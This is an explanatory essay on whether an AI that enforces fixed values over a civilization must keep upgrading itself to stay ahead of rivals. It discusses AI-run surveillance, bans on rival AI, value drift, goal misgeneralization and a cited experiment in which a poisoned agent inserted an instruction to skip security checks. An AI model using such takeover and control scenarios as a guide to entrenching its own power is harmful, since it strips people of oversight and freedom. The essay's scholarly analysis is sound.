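# Whether an AI That Enforces Fixed Values Must Keep Improving Itself to Stay Ahead

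## The enforcer, its lead and the dilemma

An AI enforcer is an artificial intelligence, or an institution made up of AIs, that has the goal of upholding a fixed set of values over a whole civilization and the power to do so. No such system exists. Philosophers and AI researchers discuss the idea because it might become possible with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. In *AGI and Lock-in*, a study for the research organization Forethought, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argued that AGI-based institutions could pursue any of a wide variety of values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

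The people and machines under an enforcer's rule may invent things that it cannot predict or defeat, so it may have to become more capable to keep up. Each improvement changes the system that holds the values. It is an open question whether an enforcer must keep improving, and whether it could do so without losing the values it exists to protect.

### A constitution with an AI behind it

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill imagines that one power dominates the world after the invention of AGI and wants some constitution to hold indefinitely. The power might be a country, a company, an alliance or a world government. It first aligns an AGI with the constitution, so that the AGI understands the text and has the goal of enforcing it. Then either the AGI runs the country outright, or every military and police robot obeys the constitution, watches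 for attempts to build robots that do not, and refers disputed cases to the AGI. The dominant power keeps copies of the AGI's weights (the numbers inside a neural network that determine its behaviour) in several places, so that no single accident destroys them all. Because the working AIs' weights change as they learn, it also reloads the original AGI to check on them. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask them what they meant.

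That last step is there because the enforcement AIs keep learning on the job. Even a plan for permanent values, then, has moving parts.

The enforcer's *rivals* are all the people, groups and AI systems that it polices and that could one day threaten it. They count as rivals even if they accept the constitution, as most of them may.

An enforcer that governed the whole world would be a *singleton*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) wrote that a singleton can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and can control major features of its domain, such as taxes and the division of territory. It could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that people hardly notice in daily life and that acts only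 as a "subtle enforcer of certain background conditions". A singleton need not be an enforcer, since the voters of a world republic might be free to change anything. MacAskill also allows for an enforcer that is not a singleton because it upholds a constitution inside a single country and does not control foreign powers.

Bostrom thought that a singleton, once formed, might remain stable forever if surveillance and other security technologies develop in ways that let it head off internal challengers. But whether it can prevent every threat depends on which threats exist, so a singleton that can do so in one century might be unable to in the next.

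### What a lead consists of

An enforcer's *capability lead* is the margin by which its ability to predict, detect and defeat threats exceeds its rivals' ability to create them. This lead can come from very different advantages.

The enforcer might be more intelligent than its rivals. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes an AI whose "cognitive superpowers" would let it do its own AI research, plan better than any human, manipulate people and break into computers across the world. Or the enforcer might have better technology, such as weapons or sensors that nobody else can match. It could hold that advantage without being more intelligent than its rivals if it had inherited the technology and kept others from learning how to build it.

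The enforcer might also stay ahead simply by having more resources than its rivals. Holden Karnofsky considered this case in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), on his blog Cold Takes, for AI that is no more intelligent than people. Training an AI system takes far more computing power than running it. On the estimates that Karnofsky used, whoever trained the first human-level system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. That is 5–10% of the world's working-age population, even before the copies earn money to rent more hardware. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson raises the possibility that the country leading in AI could come to dominate the world through economic growth alone, without acting aggressively towards anyone.

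An enforcer might need only one of these advantages, because enforcement only requires stopping threats in time. Finnveden and colleagues rest much of their case on the number of AIs available. An institution with uncontested economic and military dominance could run far more loyal AIs than there are humans and, if necessary, assign one to watch each person constantly. These AIs wouldn't need to be smarter than the people they watch. This also looks affordable. In 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent eight high-end AI chips, which together probably matched or exceeded the computation of a human brain.

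Greater numbers are no longer a good substitute for intelligence when the rival is an AI. If the rival is much more capable than its watcher at some task, the watcher may see everything it does without understanding the purpose. Finnveden and colleagues concede that a dominant institution might therefore have to be at the cutting edge of AI, possibly by prohibiting better AI. So the pressure on an enforcer to become more intelligent depends a good deal on whether it can stop others from building more intelligent machines.

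### Damage, drift and learning

*Value drift* is a change in what the enforcer actually pursues that its earlier version would have rejected. It is easily confused with two other kinds of change, one that engineers can largely prevent and one that the enforcer needs.

Digital error correction can repair damage to the enforcer, such as bits flipped in its stored weights by a failing memory chip. The simplest method is to keep several copies, compare them regularly and go with the majority. If each copy of a bit has probability p of flipping between comparisons, independently of the others, then the majority of three copies is wrong with probability 3p² − 2p³. For a p of one in a million, that is about three in a trillion. With five copies it is about one in a hundred quadrillion. More efficient codes are as reliable with much less extra storage. Repetition also protects computation: several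 machines perform each part of a calculation, and the most common output becomes the input to the next part. The number of repetitions needed for each operation grows only with the logarithm of the number of operations, so protecting a calculation of w operations takes on the order of w log w operations in total.

All of this assumes that errors occur independently. A meteor could destroy every copy in a building, so Finnveden and colleagues would spread the copies across the Earth and eventually across space.

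Error correction ensures that a machine stores and runs its program faithfully, but it doesn't prevent goal changes that result from running the program faithfully. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), by the legal scholar Peter Salib, describes an AI that is rewarded in training for making paper clips. Because it makes them by bending metal, bending metal becomes its goal, and the paper clips themselves no longer matter to it. It then trains a more capable AI on exactly the same reward. The new AI discovers casting, which produces more clips and so earns more reward, and casting becomes its goal without a single bit being corrupted. The second AI is better at earning the reward, but it is a disaster for the first AI's goal because it casts metal that could have been bent.

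Researchers call the underlying failure *goal misgeneralization*. A system learns a goal that was only correlated with the reward in training, and keeps pursuing it when that correlation no longer holds. In an experiment that Salib cites, an AI learned to open locked chests in a virtual world where chests always outnumbered keys. When the researchers put it in a world with twice as many keys as chests, it still gathered every key, though half of them were useless.

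Learning can change an enforcer's conduct without changing its values. Suppose an enforcer upholds a ban on weapons of mass destruction, and chemists find that a harmless-looking industrial process can produce nerve agent by the ton. The enforcer then starts to inspect factories that it used to leave alone. Its earlier version would have done the same with that information, so its values have not drifted.

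Real cases would often be less clear, since what the earlier version "would have rejected" depends on how much someone explains to it first. Finnveden and colleagues suggest some signs of drift. The later version's goals may plainly contradict the values its predecessor stated. A short, faithful summary of the later version's reasoning may convince the earlier one that its successor has broken a rule that was never to be broken. Or the later version's verdicts may depend on something that should be irrelevant by its own standards, such as the order in which it met the arguments. These tests should catch gross drift, but they help less when the concepts used to state a goal change meaning. For example, a constitution that protects "persons" gives uncertain guidance about digital minds that can merge and split, and it is hard to say whether a surprising ruling about them would be drift or learning.

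### Changing oneself and building a successor

An *upgrade* is any change that makes the enforcer more capable. The enforcer can upgrade by modifying itself, for instance by retraining on new data, or by building a *successor*, a new AI system that takes over its role. Intuitively, the two differ because someone who studies for a degree seems to stay in charge of the result in a way that someone who appoints an heir does not.

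For an AI, there is little difference between creating a more capable system and becoming one. Salib argues that in either case the result may not share the AI's goals. In a reply to readers of a shorter version, Salib added that the changed system would not want to change back, because it would then have its own goals to preserve. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they act on, makes the same point more generally by describing such an agent's future self as another part of its environment. It compares the problem to royal succession. A monarch may be unable to fully specify the heir's goals, and the heir will have to act in situations that the monarch never understood.

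Both routes therefore leave a less capable system to judge a more capable one. Finnveden and colleagues point out that a tester at least as competent as the system under test can spot any clue that would give the test away and can recognize a harmful act as harmful. An upgrade deliberately gives up that assurance. The two routes do differ in the handover. An enforcer that builds a successor can hold on to power until its checks are done, whereas one that rewrites itself has overwritten the version that would have done the checking, unless it saved a copy beforehand.

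Some upgrades put the values at less risk than others. Exact copies of an AI start with the same goals, but Salib notes that large groups of agents often behave in ways that diverge from their members' aims, and that copies with a self-regarding goal ("maximize the metal that I bend") would compete with one another. Salib rates faster hardware as relatively low-risk, but adds that a mind running at enormous speed would face different opportunities and might acquire new priorities. An enforcer that can keep its lead by adding machines is therefore in a much better position than one that has to become more intelligent.

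### The dilemma

The argument that an enforcer cannot last runs as follows.

1. To uphold its values, an enforcer needs a capability lead over its rivals.
2. Its rivals advance.
3. So the enforcer must upgrade, or its lead will run out.
4. Each upgrade may cause value drift.
5. No check on an upgrade is complete, so some drift can get through.
6. So, over a long enough time, either the lead or the values fail.

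Steps 3 and 6 are inferences, and neither is conclusive. Whether the enforcer needs a lead (premise 1) is mainly a philosophical question about what enforcement requires. Even if premise 1 is true, step 3 does not follow if the enforcer can hold everyone else back without improving further.

Growth models and the history of technological leads bear on whether rivals advance (premise 2) and by how much. A RAND report on AGI and economic dominance describes two views. On one, rivals invest and imitate, so early advantages erode and only the speed is in doubt. On the other, AGI may differ from earlier technologies in ways that let a leader entrench itself permanently. The report is about competing states, however, while an enforcer polices its rivals, which should slow imitation. Technological progress might also end. If an enforcer survived intact to *technological maturity*, the hypothetical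 point at which all major technologies have been invented, it would have no further inventions to keep up with.

Both theorems and experiments address the risk of drift (premise 4). In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) concluded from a formal model of an ideal agent that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates what a modification will do and judges the resulting future by its present goals. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) relaxes the assumption that the agent is ideal and concludes that imperfect optimization can make alignment deteriorate exponentially through self-modification, while inaccurate knowledge alone does not.

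Researchers have begun to measure such effects in current systems. *SAHOO* (2026) tracks drift over repeated cycles of self-improvement. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveys this work and reports that even benign further training can weaken a model's safety. It also describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno in which one AI agent rewrites another. Contaminated tasks led the rewriting agent to add a standing instruction to skip a security check on web connections. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless tasks, even after further rounds on clean tasks. A bad instruction is much simpler than a change of values, but the experiment shows that a fault can outlast the conditions that produced it.

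Whether checks can ever be complete (premise 5) depends partly on theorems about trust between an agent and its successor, and partly on how well proposed checking procedures work. Pu and colleagues point out that when a system changes how it improves itself, earlier verification results may no longer hold. An enforcer that made such a change would have to recheck those results.

The final step needs probability models, because "may cause drift" and "a long enough time" do not together imply failure. It matters whether the risk per upgrade stays above some floor or keeps falling. MacAskill describes one way it might fall, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity". Rulers who are secure for 10 years use that time to secure the next 20, then use those 20 to secure the following 40. An enforcer could in principle do the same with its own reliability. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely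 than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, leaving aside alien civilizations, but they say they have no argument that identifies and rules out every source of drift. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because it would be compatible with complete stagnation.

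## Arguments that a dominant AI could stop improving

An enforcer can keep its capability lead either by improving itself or by holding back its rivals. The fullest case for holding back rivals is in part 8 of *AGI and Lock-in*, where Finnveden and colleagues argue that AI of roughly human level could keep control of a civilization for millions of years. They focused on human-level AI because they understood it better than superintelligence and did not think their argument needed anything more capable.

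### Control without superintelligence

The argument assumes an institution that already has uncontested military and economic dominance, can make any number of AIs that reliably share its goals, and tries to stay in power. These strong assumptions give the enforcer its lead from the start, so the only question is whether the lead would last.

Human governments depend on people who may stop cooperating. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and power workers can go on strike. An institution whose own AIs command the army, gather intelligence and run the power stations does not have that weakness. Its opponents cannot bring it down just by withholding cooperation. They have to act, and a loyal AI can watch for that. The AIs will make mistakes, but Finnveden and colleagues expect any serious attempt to destabilize the institution to take a long series of actions with a clear potential for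 danger. Each mistake the institution discovers also lets it make the next one less likely. Finnveden and colleagues do not think the scale of the task is an obstacle either, since the Chinese government already administers close to a fifth of humanity.

Watching everyone all the time would be very expensive at first. At the 2022 price of $10 an hour each, personal watchers for eight billion people would cost about $700 trillion a year, about seven times the world's economic output. Finnveden and colleagues' argument relies on the price falling. Estimates of its past decline range from 6-fold to 300-fold per decade. Another decade of decline at those rates would cut the annual cost to between $2 trillion and $120 trillion, in a world that AGI had probably made much richer. An enforcer that wants to rely on having many watchers therefore has a reason not to freeze technology too soon.

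They also doubt that an institution would need to watch everyone so closely, though they call this part of the argument more speculative. It might only need to control the weapons that could threaten it and stop people from leaving for parts of space it does not govern. It would need to control ideas only in special cases, for instance if certain arguments could unsettle its own AIs. The population might even keep the power to change the system by voting, although an enforcer of fixed values would have to exempt those values from the vote.

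All this works less well against an AI more capable than its watchers, so Finnveden and colleagues allow that the institution may need to be at the cutting edge, possibly by prohibiting anything better. The prohibition is the important part for an enforcer that treats its own upgrades as a risk, because an AI that never changes can stay at the cutting edge forever if nobody else may build a better one. They also describe an institution that chooses a less effective kind of AI because that kind has more stable goals, and then prevents everyone else from exceeding that level.

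Whether an AI that enforces fixed values can stop improving depends on whether it can stay dominant in some other way. It might suppress its rivals' research, outnumber them, hold out until there is nothing left to invent, or rely on defence being easier than attack.

### Suppressing rivals' research

A ban on better AI depends on the enforcer recognizing the forbidden work before it succeeds. The enforcer has a fair chance of doing so, because the people and AIs doing the research are no more capable than its own. Once a superior AI is running, the enforcer may no longer be able to understand it. A state can survive thousands of unsolved burglaries and get better at catching burglars, but an enforcer that misses one superior AI may never get to learn from the mistake.

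Secret research also gets easier as computation gets cheaper. The same fall in prices that makes watchers affordable would, over a decade, cut the cost of a project's computing from $1 billion to between $3 million and $170 million, even without better algorithms. The enforcer could ration chips, but it would then be suppressing hardware as well as AI, and each further decade of general progress would add another technology to ration.

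A chemist or mathematician working on a permitted problem may accidentally discover something dangerous that the enforcer never thought to forbid. To know in advance which lines of research are dangerous, the enforcer has to pursue them partway itself, which means learning new things and perhaps encountering the arguments it most wants to avoid. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a sufficiently fearful institution could leave unnecessary technologies and philosophical ideas alone and make everyone else do the same. That would prevent many accidents, but it would also prevent any useful discoveries in the same areas.

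Halting technological progress could eventually destroy the AI's civilization. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of ending humanity or permanently collapsing civilization. If that risk stayed constant, a civilization that halted at today's level of technology would have only about a 37% chance of lasting a million years. An AI civilization should do much better, since it could run on nuclear power while dust from an asteroid impact or a supervolcano blocked sunlight. But the Sun will probably consume the Earth in seven to eight billion years, which would destroy an enforcer that had banned research before anyone could build a starship.

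An enforcer would therefore want to stop improving late enough to have monitoring systems that use few resources and the means to leave the planet, but early enough that no rival can build something the enforcer does not understand. There may be no such point, and if there is, the enforcer would have to identify it without knowing what it would have learned from further research.

### Outnumbering them

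A dominant AI could use many watchers instead of improving itself if the watchers can understand what they see, or if many of them working together can understand what one cannot. Finnveden and colleagues suggest something like this when they discuss how an institution might test AIs stronger than the ones it has. Many fast systems, they suggest, might together be more capable than a single system that is slower and slightly stronger. This does not imply that a crowd of human-level AIs could follow the plans of a mind far beyond all of them. The crowd also loses its advantage entirely if the rival can get enough hardware to copy itself.

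If every machine watcher runs the same software, they also all share its flaws, a weakness that large numbers of people do not have. Finnveden and colleagues say that cybersecurity is their main uncertainty about how much control an institution would need, because some attacks might cause worldwide trouble if power is centralized but much less harm if it is decentralized. An enforcer could run several different designs, but it would then have to keep several sets of values in line.

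A numerical advantage also depends on resources. An enforcer that runs a thousand AIs for each one its rivals run is safe only while it keeps that ratio. An economy it does not control may grow faster than its own, and the difference in growth rates would determine how fast an enforcer that has stopped improving loses its lead. The enforcer can avoid this risk by controlling who may own hardware. Its numbers then serve mainly to make the ban on rival AI enforceable, and they are a much less convincing defence once that ban has failed.

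### Waiting for technological maturity

If technology eventually reaches maturity, the point at which little is left to invent, an AI enforcing fixed values would have to keep improving only until then. MacAskill expects the disruption from new inventions to decline well before that point, as fewer possible inventions remain.

However, an enforcer has to keep improving until it reaches maturity. If it freezes only itself, its rivals will reach maturity first, and if it freezes the whole world's technology, no one will. The upgrades it needs may be the most dangerous of all, since they would include the steps from human-level AI to the most capable AI that physics allows. Maturity does limit the number of upgrades, which could greatly affect the total risk.

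MacAskill's "lock-in escape velocity" is a way that a temporary lead could become permanent, in which rulers use each secure period to secure another twice as long. If the first period lasts 10 years, 17 periods cover about 1.3 million years. Because the periods keep doubling, the number of times the rulers must renew their hold grows only with the logarithm of the time. MacAskill thinks the process could start before anyone has the means of permanent control. It could begin with something modest, such as staying in office, and only later extend to fixing particular laws. But the rulers get from one period to the next by developing better means of control, and if those means include more capable AI, they are still upgrading their enforcer.

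Maturity also might not be as calm as MacAskill expects. In *Can Goodness Compete?*, a July 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith noted that writers about the distant future often assume a civilization will eventually have all possible technology and can then do whatever it wants with the world. He said it was unclear whether that is true. Some technologies might let a small group destroy everything, and an enforcer at maturity would face that danger permanently.

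### A lasting advantage of defence over attack

International relations scholars use the term "defence dominance" for situations where holding territory is much easier and cheaper than taking it. Even a weak power can then keep what it has. MacAskill suggests that if defence keeps this advantage up to and beyond technological maturity, a stable balance of power could last without anyone ruling the world. An AI enforcing fixed values could then let its rivals overtake it, because their lead would not help them defeat it.

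There is little historical evidence that defenders can keep an advantage permanently. Castles and trenches favoured defenders for a while, until attackers found ways round them. MacAskill thinks space might be different, because star systems could be so hard to conquer that whoever settles one first keeps it indefinitely. Carlsmith said people often tell him they are confident of this, but he plainly did not share their confidence. A commenter on his talk put the chance that defence has the advantage in space at perhaps 80%, but worried about vacuum decay. This is a hypothetical event in which a patch of space drops to a lower energy state and the change spreads at close to the speed of light, destroying everything in its path. If anyone could trigger it, a group with very few resources could defeat any defence, and somebody would have to police every inhabited place.

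Defence dominance can also work against an enforcer, because it protects whoever holds the ground, including rebels. Unlike a state defending its borders, an enforcer has to be able to reach every place where people might break its rules, so its values may lapse in any colony it cannot conquer. It gains from defence dominance only if it occupies everything worth occupying before anyone else does. Similarly, Finnveden and colleagues think that people escaping into space would probably stop being a danger once the institution had sent out its own wave of settlers and controlled all the resources within reach.

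Finnveden and colleagues treat aliens as the main exception to their argument, because an enforcer cannot ban research in an alien civilization, which might already be stronger when the two first meet. If no one can take occupied territory, an enforcer that has stopped improving keeps what it holds. If invasion works, they think it is hard to say what would happen. Under the models they consider best, the first sighting of another civilization is billions of years away, so aliens give an enforcer little reason to improve in the next few million years. They are a better reason not to stop improving permanently. The danger would eventually pass, because in about 150 billion years the expansion of space will have put all but the nearest few dozen galaxies out of reach. An enforcer that ruled its own cluster by then would never meet an outsider again.

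### Whether a singleton would want new technology

Even an enforcer that could safely stop improving might continue. Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that agents with very different final goals would share many intermediate ones, such as greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. He expected a superintelligent singleton to perfect whatever technologies helped it shape the world as it wanted, probably including self-replicating space probes and molecular manufacturing.

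In a note to that passage he turned the question round and listed reasons for a singleton to leave a technology undeveloped.

- It foresees no use for the technology.
- The cost of development is too high for the expected benefit, perhaps because the singleton cares little about the distant future.
- One of its final values requires it to stay away from that line of research.
- It is not certain of remaining stable, so it avoids technologies that would help rebels or would make its own collapse more destructive, such as easy ways of producing weapons of mass destruction.
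- It once made a binding commitment not to develop the technology, and the commitment still holds even though it has become inconvenient.

Bostrom added that some present reasons for developing technology, such as unwanted arms races, would not apply to a singleton. This is central to the dilemma because the pressure on an enforcer to keep improving comes from an arms race. But his remark concerns an agent with no significant rivals, and an enforcer is in that position only as long as it prevents rivals from arising. The arms race therefore stops only while the ban works.

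Bostrom allowed that greater intelligence is not always worth acquiring. He gave the example of the sea squirt larva, which swims about until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for life, and digests part of its own brain. An agent with access to reliable experts may likewise have little need to become more intelligent itself. Bostrom saw an enormous benefit in the special case of an agent that has open-ended goals and is in a position to become the first superintelligence, and so to decide the future. An enforcer that already governs is past that point, so more intelligence would bring it comparatively little benefit, and the risk to its values is a reason against improving further.

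The case for continuing to acquire resources is stronger. Bostrom pointed out that once a singleton can launch self-reproducing probes, acquiring more resources would take so little effort that it might keep strengthening its defences indefinitely, even if each addition helped only slightly. But such an enforcer would be growing by adding machines, which puts its values at less risk than becoming more intelligent does.

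### Goertzel's AI Nanny

*Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011), describes a guardian AI that deliberately limits its own growth. It would be somewhat more intelligent than people, perhaps by as much as people exceed apes, and would have access to worldwide surveillance and control a great many robots. Its built-in goals would strongly inhibit it from changing those goals or rapidly changing its general intelligence. It would prevent the development of technologies that threatened its work, avoid actions that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew of them, and hand control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. It would aim to delay the "Singularity", a runaway growth of machine intelligence, until people understood how to bring it about safely. The abstract of *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity* (Goertzel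 2012) also allows for a nanny that would prevent the Singularity forever, which is much closer to an AI that enforces fixed values.

Goertzel accepted that the AI nanny would give up the chance to become dramatically more intelligent, and thought this was worthwhile for a limited time. When critics asked how it would notice somebody building a smarter machine, he compared it to a highly intelligent person supervising the projects of a room full of chimpanzees. The comparison is fair for unaided humans, but it fails if people have AIs nearly as capable as the nanny. The nanny's safety therefore depends on gaining a wide lead early and policing AI research from then on.

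Goertzel had a similar answer to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who had argued that advanced AIs would tend to seek resources and power. He thought this held for an AI competing with others of about the same strength. The nanny would have no such competitors unless someone got past its defences and created a comparable AI, or it encountered alien minds.

Critics discussed the proposal on the forum LessWrong, in a thread that Althaus (2011) opened with *LINK*. The commenter jimrandomh agreed that a cap on intelligence was probably a good safeguard, but only for a short time and as a step in testing. The commenter argued that avoiding self-modification does not entirely solve the problem of keeping goals stable, because an AI's values can still drift as the world changes, along with the definitions that the AI uses to make sense of it. For example, digital minds would raise this problem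 for a constitution that protects "persons", even if the AI enforcing it had never modified its own code.

This objection seriously weakens the idea that an enforcer can protect its values simply by refusing to upgrade. If the world keeps changing, the enforcer must either apply old definitions to new things or learn, and learning may also change its values. Finnveden and colleagues see the same problem and describe an extreme remedy, halting technological progress and social change in general so that the enforcer never meets a case its makers had not considered. They think technological progress alone is unlikely to cause drift, and worry more about philosophical arguments and unfamiliar dilemmas. Even so, an enforcer could be most confident of keeping its values if it stopped society from changing as well as itself.

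The same commenter noticed that the nanny's instructions conflict. The better AI due to take over within 200 years is itself a threatening technology, and somebody has to research it and build prototypes. Carl Shulman, later a co-author of *AGI and Lock-in*, suggested in reply that the ban was probably meant to cover only unauthorized or unsupervised advances. That reading resolves the contradiction, but the research would continue, and the enforcer would have to supervise the development of an AI more capable than itself.

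According to the reference page *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon suggested that building a limited guardian, or "nanny", would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of "Friendly AI", meaning a superintelligence that reliably keeps humane goals. Goertzel found that implausible because he thought keeping goals intact through radical self-improvement was a hard problem that the nanny avoids. He has a point about self-improvement, but the nanny still needs the right goals to begin with, and it controls the world while people find out whether it has them.

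### Whether fixed values lose to competition

The opposing view is that an enforcer that stops improving, or improves only as far as its values allow, will eventually lose to something less constrained. The philosopher Nick Land gives the starkest version of this argument in his essay *Against Orthogonality*, a reply to Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Land argues that drives usually considered mere means, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources, are the only real ends, and that a mind devoted to improving itself will outcompete one that serves any other purpose. Pollack, in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, describes the disagreement as one about whether there is any higher purpose. Bostrom's side considers it an error to turn a means such as gathering resources into an end in itself, while Land denies that any higher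 end ever existed. A later restatement, *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, refers to the "compute penalty" of a dumb goal and bases the argument on selection among competing agents.

Land conflates two claims that have opposite consequences for an enforcer. One is that minds abandon arbitrary goals as they become more intelligent. If that is true, upgrading is the surest way for an enforcer to lose its values, so it has a strong reason to stop. In Land's own thought experiment, someone offers Gandhi a pill that will vastly increase his intelligence but may change his values in ways he cannot foresee without taking it. Land thinks refusing is self-defeating because it means trusting something more than intelligence. But an enforcer built to uphold a constitution is designed to trust the constitution more than intelligence, so it would refuse. It could also look for a weaker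 pill with more predictable effects, an option Land leaves out.

Land's other claim, that minds with fixed goals lose to minds without them, may well be right about agents that compete freely. But a mind cannot outcompete an enforcer that prevents anyone from building it. For the claim to apply to an established enforcer, Land would have to show that bans on rival minds always fail. Whether they do depends on surveillance and secret research, and a theory of intelligence is of little help in predicting those.

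The economist Robin Hanson doubts value lock-in on historical grounds. *On Value Drift* (2018) treats drift as normal, since people's values have changed throughout history and will probably keep changing, and in 2022 Hanson raised his doubts about MacAskill's account of lock-in. MacAskill answers arguments from history by noting that a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles into a slot. He argues that past values changed partly because rulers died, because they could not choose what the next generation would believe, and because outsiders conquered them, and that AGI might remove all of these causes. That seems a good reply to the bare claim that values have always changed, but it leaves open whether these are the only important causes.

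*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), Hanson's earlier work on space settlement, suggests one form of competition that might survive under an enforcer. In it, settlers race outwards and burn resources for speed, and those most willing to do so take the frontier. An enforcer that controls every launch can forbid this race at home, but it cannot supervise ships thousands of light years away, so it has to rely on the values it sent with them. Finnveden and colleagues think lock-in is still possible if each expedition carries a perfect copy of the original values and preset rules for settling differences when branches meet. If the copies are imperfect, the branches that expand fastest will end up with the most territory, and the enforcer's own descendants will compete as Hanson's settlers do.

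Carlsmith's version of the worry is the most careful of the three. He separates races that everyone would like to call off, which better coordination might prevent, from contests in which some values are inherently an advantage. He doubts that an agent with good values can always copy a ruthless agent's strategy and then use what it wins differently, which is why many people assume that contests of the second kind are rare. His main example is a "locust", an agent that wants only to grow and to consume resources as fast as possible. If burning a whole galaxy gets the locust to the next one 1% sooner, it will burn the galaxy. An agent that wanted the galaxy for something else cannot copy that strategy without losing what it was competing for. Nobody can bargain with the locust to end the race either, because the locust likes racing.

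Several of the other handicaps on Carlsmith's list closely fit an enforcer. A competitor may save money by not caring whether its successors share its values. It may also be less cautious, accept no moral limits on its methods, or have no frail humans to protect. An enforcer that tests every upgrade at length would be slower than a rival that tests none, so its devotion to fixed values would put it at a disadvantage in open competition.

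Carlsmith's remedy, though, is to constrain the competition, through measures such as bans on creating locust-like agents and limits on space settlement, technological progress and military power. He thinks the best futures would need a good deal of this, at least against locusts, but he also finds it frightening because the same powers could produce tyranny or permanent stagnation. So his argument does not show that an enforcer must lose. If anything, it explains why someone might want one, but it leaves open whether anybody can constrain competition so thoroughly for so long.

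He gives some reasons for doubt that would remain even under a ban on outside rivals. Selection also happens inside the institution that enforces the ban, as it does at many other levels. An enforcer made of billions of AIs has departments, and a department that comes to value its own budget and staff for their own sake may end up with more of both. Over time, the means of enforcement could displace the values they were meant to serve.

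Finnveden and colleagues offer a partial answer when they discuss the digital equivalent of disease. Natural selection requires variation, which in living things comes from errors in copying genes. Error correction would remove almost all such errors from a population of AIs, leaving only differences that come from each AI's experience. The enforcing institution could limit those by frequently returning its AIs to a tested state. Selection would have very little variation to act on if the AIs rarely learned anything new, and more if they kept learning in order to understand a changing world or stay ahead of it.

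## Growth models: when a lead widens, holds or shrinks

How long an enforcer can stay ahead without improving depends on how fast its rivals improve, and simple growth models give rough estimates of that time. Let E be the enforcer's capability and R its rivals', each reduced to a single number. The lead is the ratio L = E/R. An enforcer ten times as capable as its rivals has a lead of 10, and at L = 1 the lead is gone. R is what the rivals could achieve together, since they may pool their efforts. Nobody has measured E or R for anything like an enforcer, so any numbers used in the formulas are illustrations.

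### A frozen enforcer

If the enforcer stops improving while its rivals grow at a steady rate g_R, its lead shrinks exponentially from its starting value L₀ and runs out after ln(L₀)/g_R years. A tenfold lead lasts about 3.3 years if rivals double their capability every year, and about 78 years if they grow by 3% a year.

The time a lead lasts grows only with the logarithm of its size, so a hundredfold lead lasts just twice as long as a tenfold one. Against rivals who double every year, even a millionfold lead is gone in 20 years. Slowing the rivals down works much better, since halving their growth rate doubles how long any lead lasts.

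### An enforcer that keeps pace

If both sides grow exponentially, the ratio between them changes at a rate of g_E − g_R, the difference between their growth rates, so the lead holds when the rates are equal. Tom Davidson's essay for Forethought on whether one country could outgrow the world starts from this equal-rates case, in which an American economy eight times the size of Britain's stays eight times as large.

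The ratio stays constant only because the enforcer improves as fast as its rivals. At 3% a year, capability doubles about every 23 years, so an enforcer that wants to keep its lead for a thousand years has to double its own capability some 43 times. It could do this in many small upgrades or a few large ones, and the choice affects the risk to its values. If it grows slightly more slowly than its rivals, its lead shrinks gradually. An enforcer that grows by 2% a year while its rivals grow by 3% would take about 236 years to lose a tenfold lead, three times as long as one that has stopped improving.

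### Rivals who copy

Rivals do not have to discover everything for themselves. A standard way to model copying is

dR/dt = g_R R + c(E − R).

Each year, the rivals gain g_R R from their own research and also close a fraction c of the gap between themselves and the enforcer. Dividing their total gain by R gives their growth rate, g_R + c(L − 1). The lead stops changing when this equals the enforcer's growth rate g_E, which happens when L = 1 + (g_E − g_R)/c.

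If the enforcer's growth rate is 0.2 a year higher than its rivals achieve through their own research, and c is 0.5, the lead settles at 1.4, whether it started at 10 or at 1.1. Even if the enforcer keeps that research advantage forever, it ends up only 40% ahead. If its research is no faster than theirs, its margin shrinks towards zero, however large it was at the start.

The economists Nelson and Phelps proposed this model in 1966 for countries catching up with a technological leader. *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion* (Benhabib and Spiegel, 2002) compares it with a "logistic" version in which technology is harder to adopt the further ahead it is. The copying term becomes cR(1 − R/E), so copying never adds more than c to the rivals' growth rate, however large the lead. With the same numbers as before, the lead settles at 1.67 but takes much longer to get there.

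| Years | Lead if copying is equally easy at any distance | Lead if copying is harder at a distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 2.4 | 7.8 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 6.2 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 2.1 |

The two versions can also give different long-run outcomes. If the growth gap is 0.6 instead of 0.2, Nelson and Phelps's version still gives a stable lead of 2.2. In the logistic version, the gap now exceeds the copying rate, so the rivals fall behind without limit.

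Benhabib and Spiegel tested both versions on the productivity of 84 countries between 1960 and 1995, and the data favoured the logistic one. They estimated that a country needed an average of 1.78 years of schooling in 1960 to gain on the United States. Of the 27 countries below that level, 22 fell further behind. By 1995 the threshold had risen, but only four countries were still below it. A leader may therefore not be able to rely for long on its followers being too backward to copy it. Years of schooling are also a poor guide to what a rival with its own AIs could absorb.

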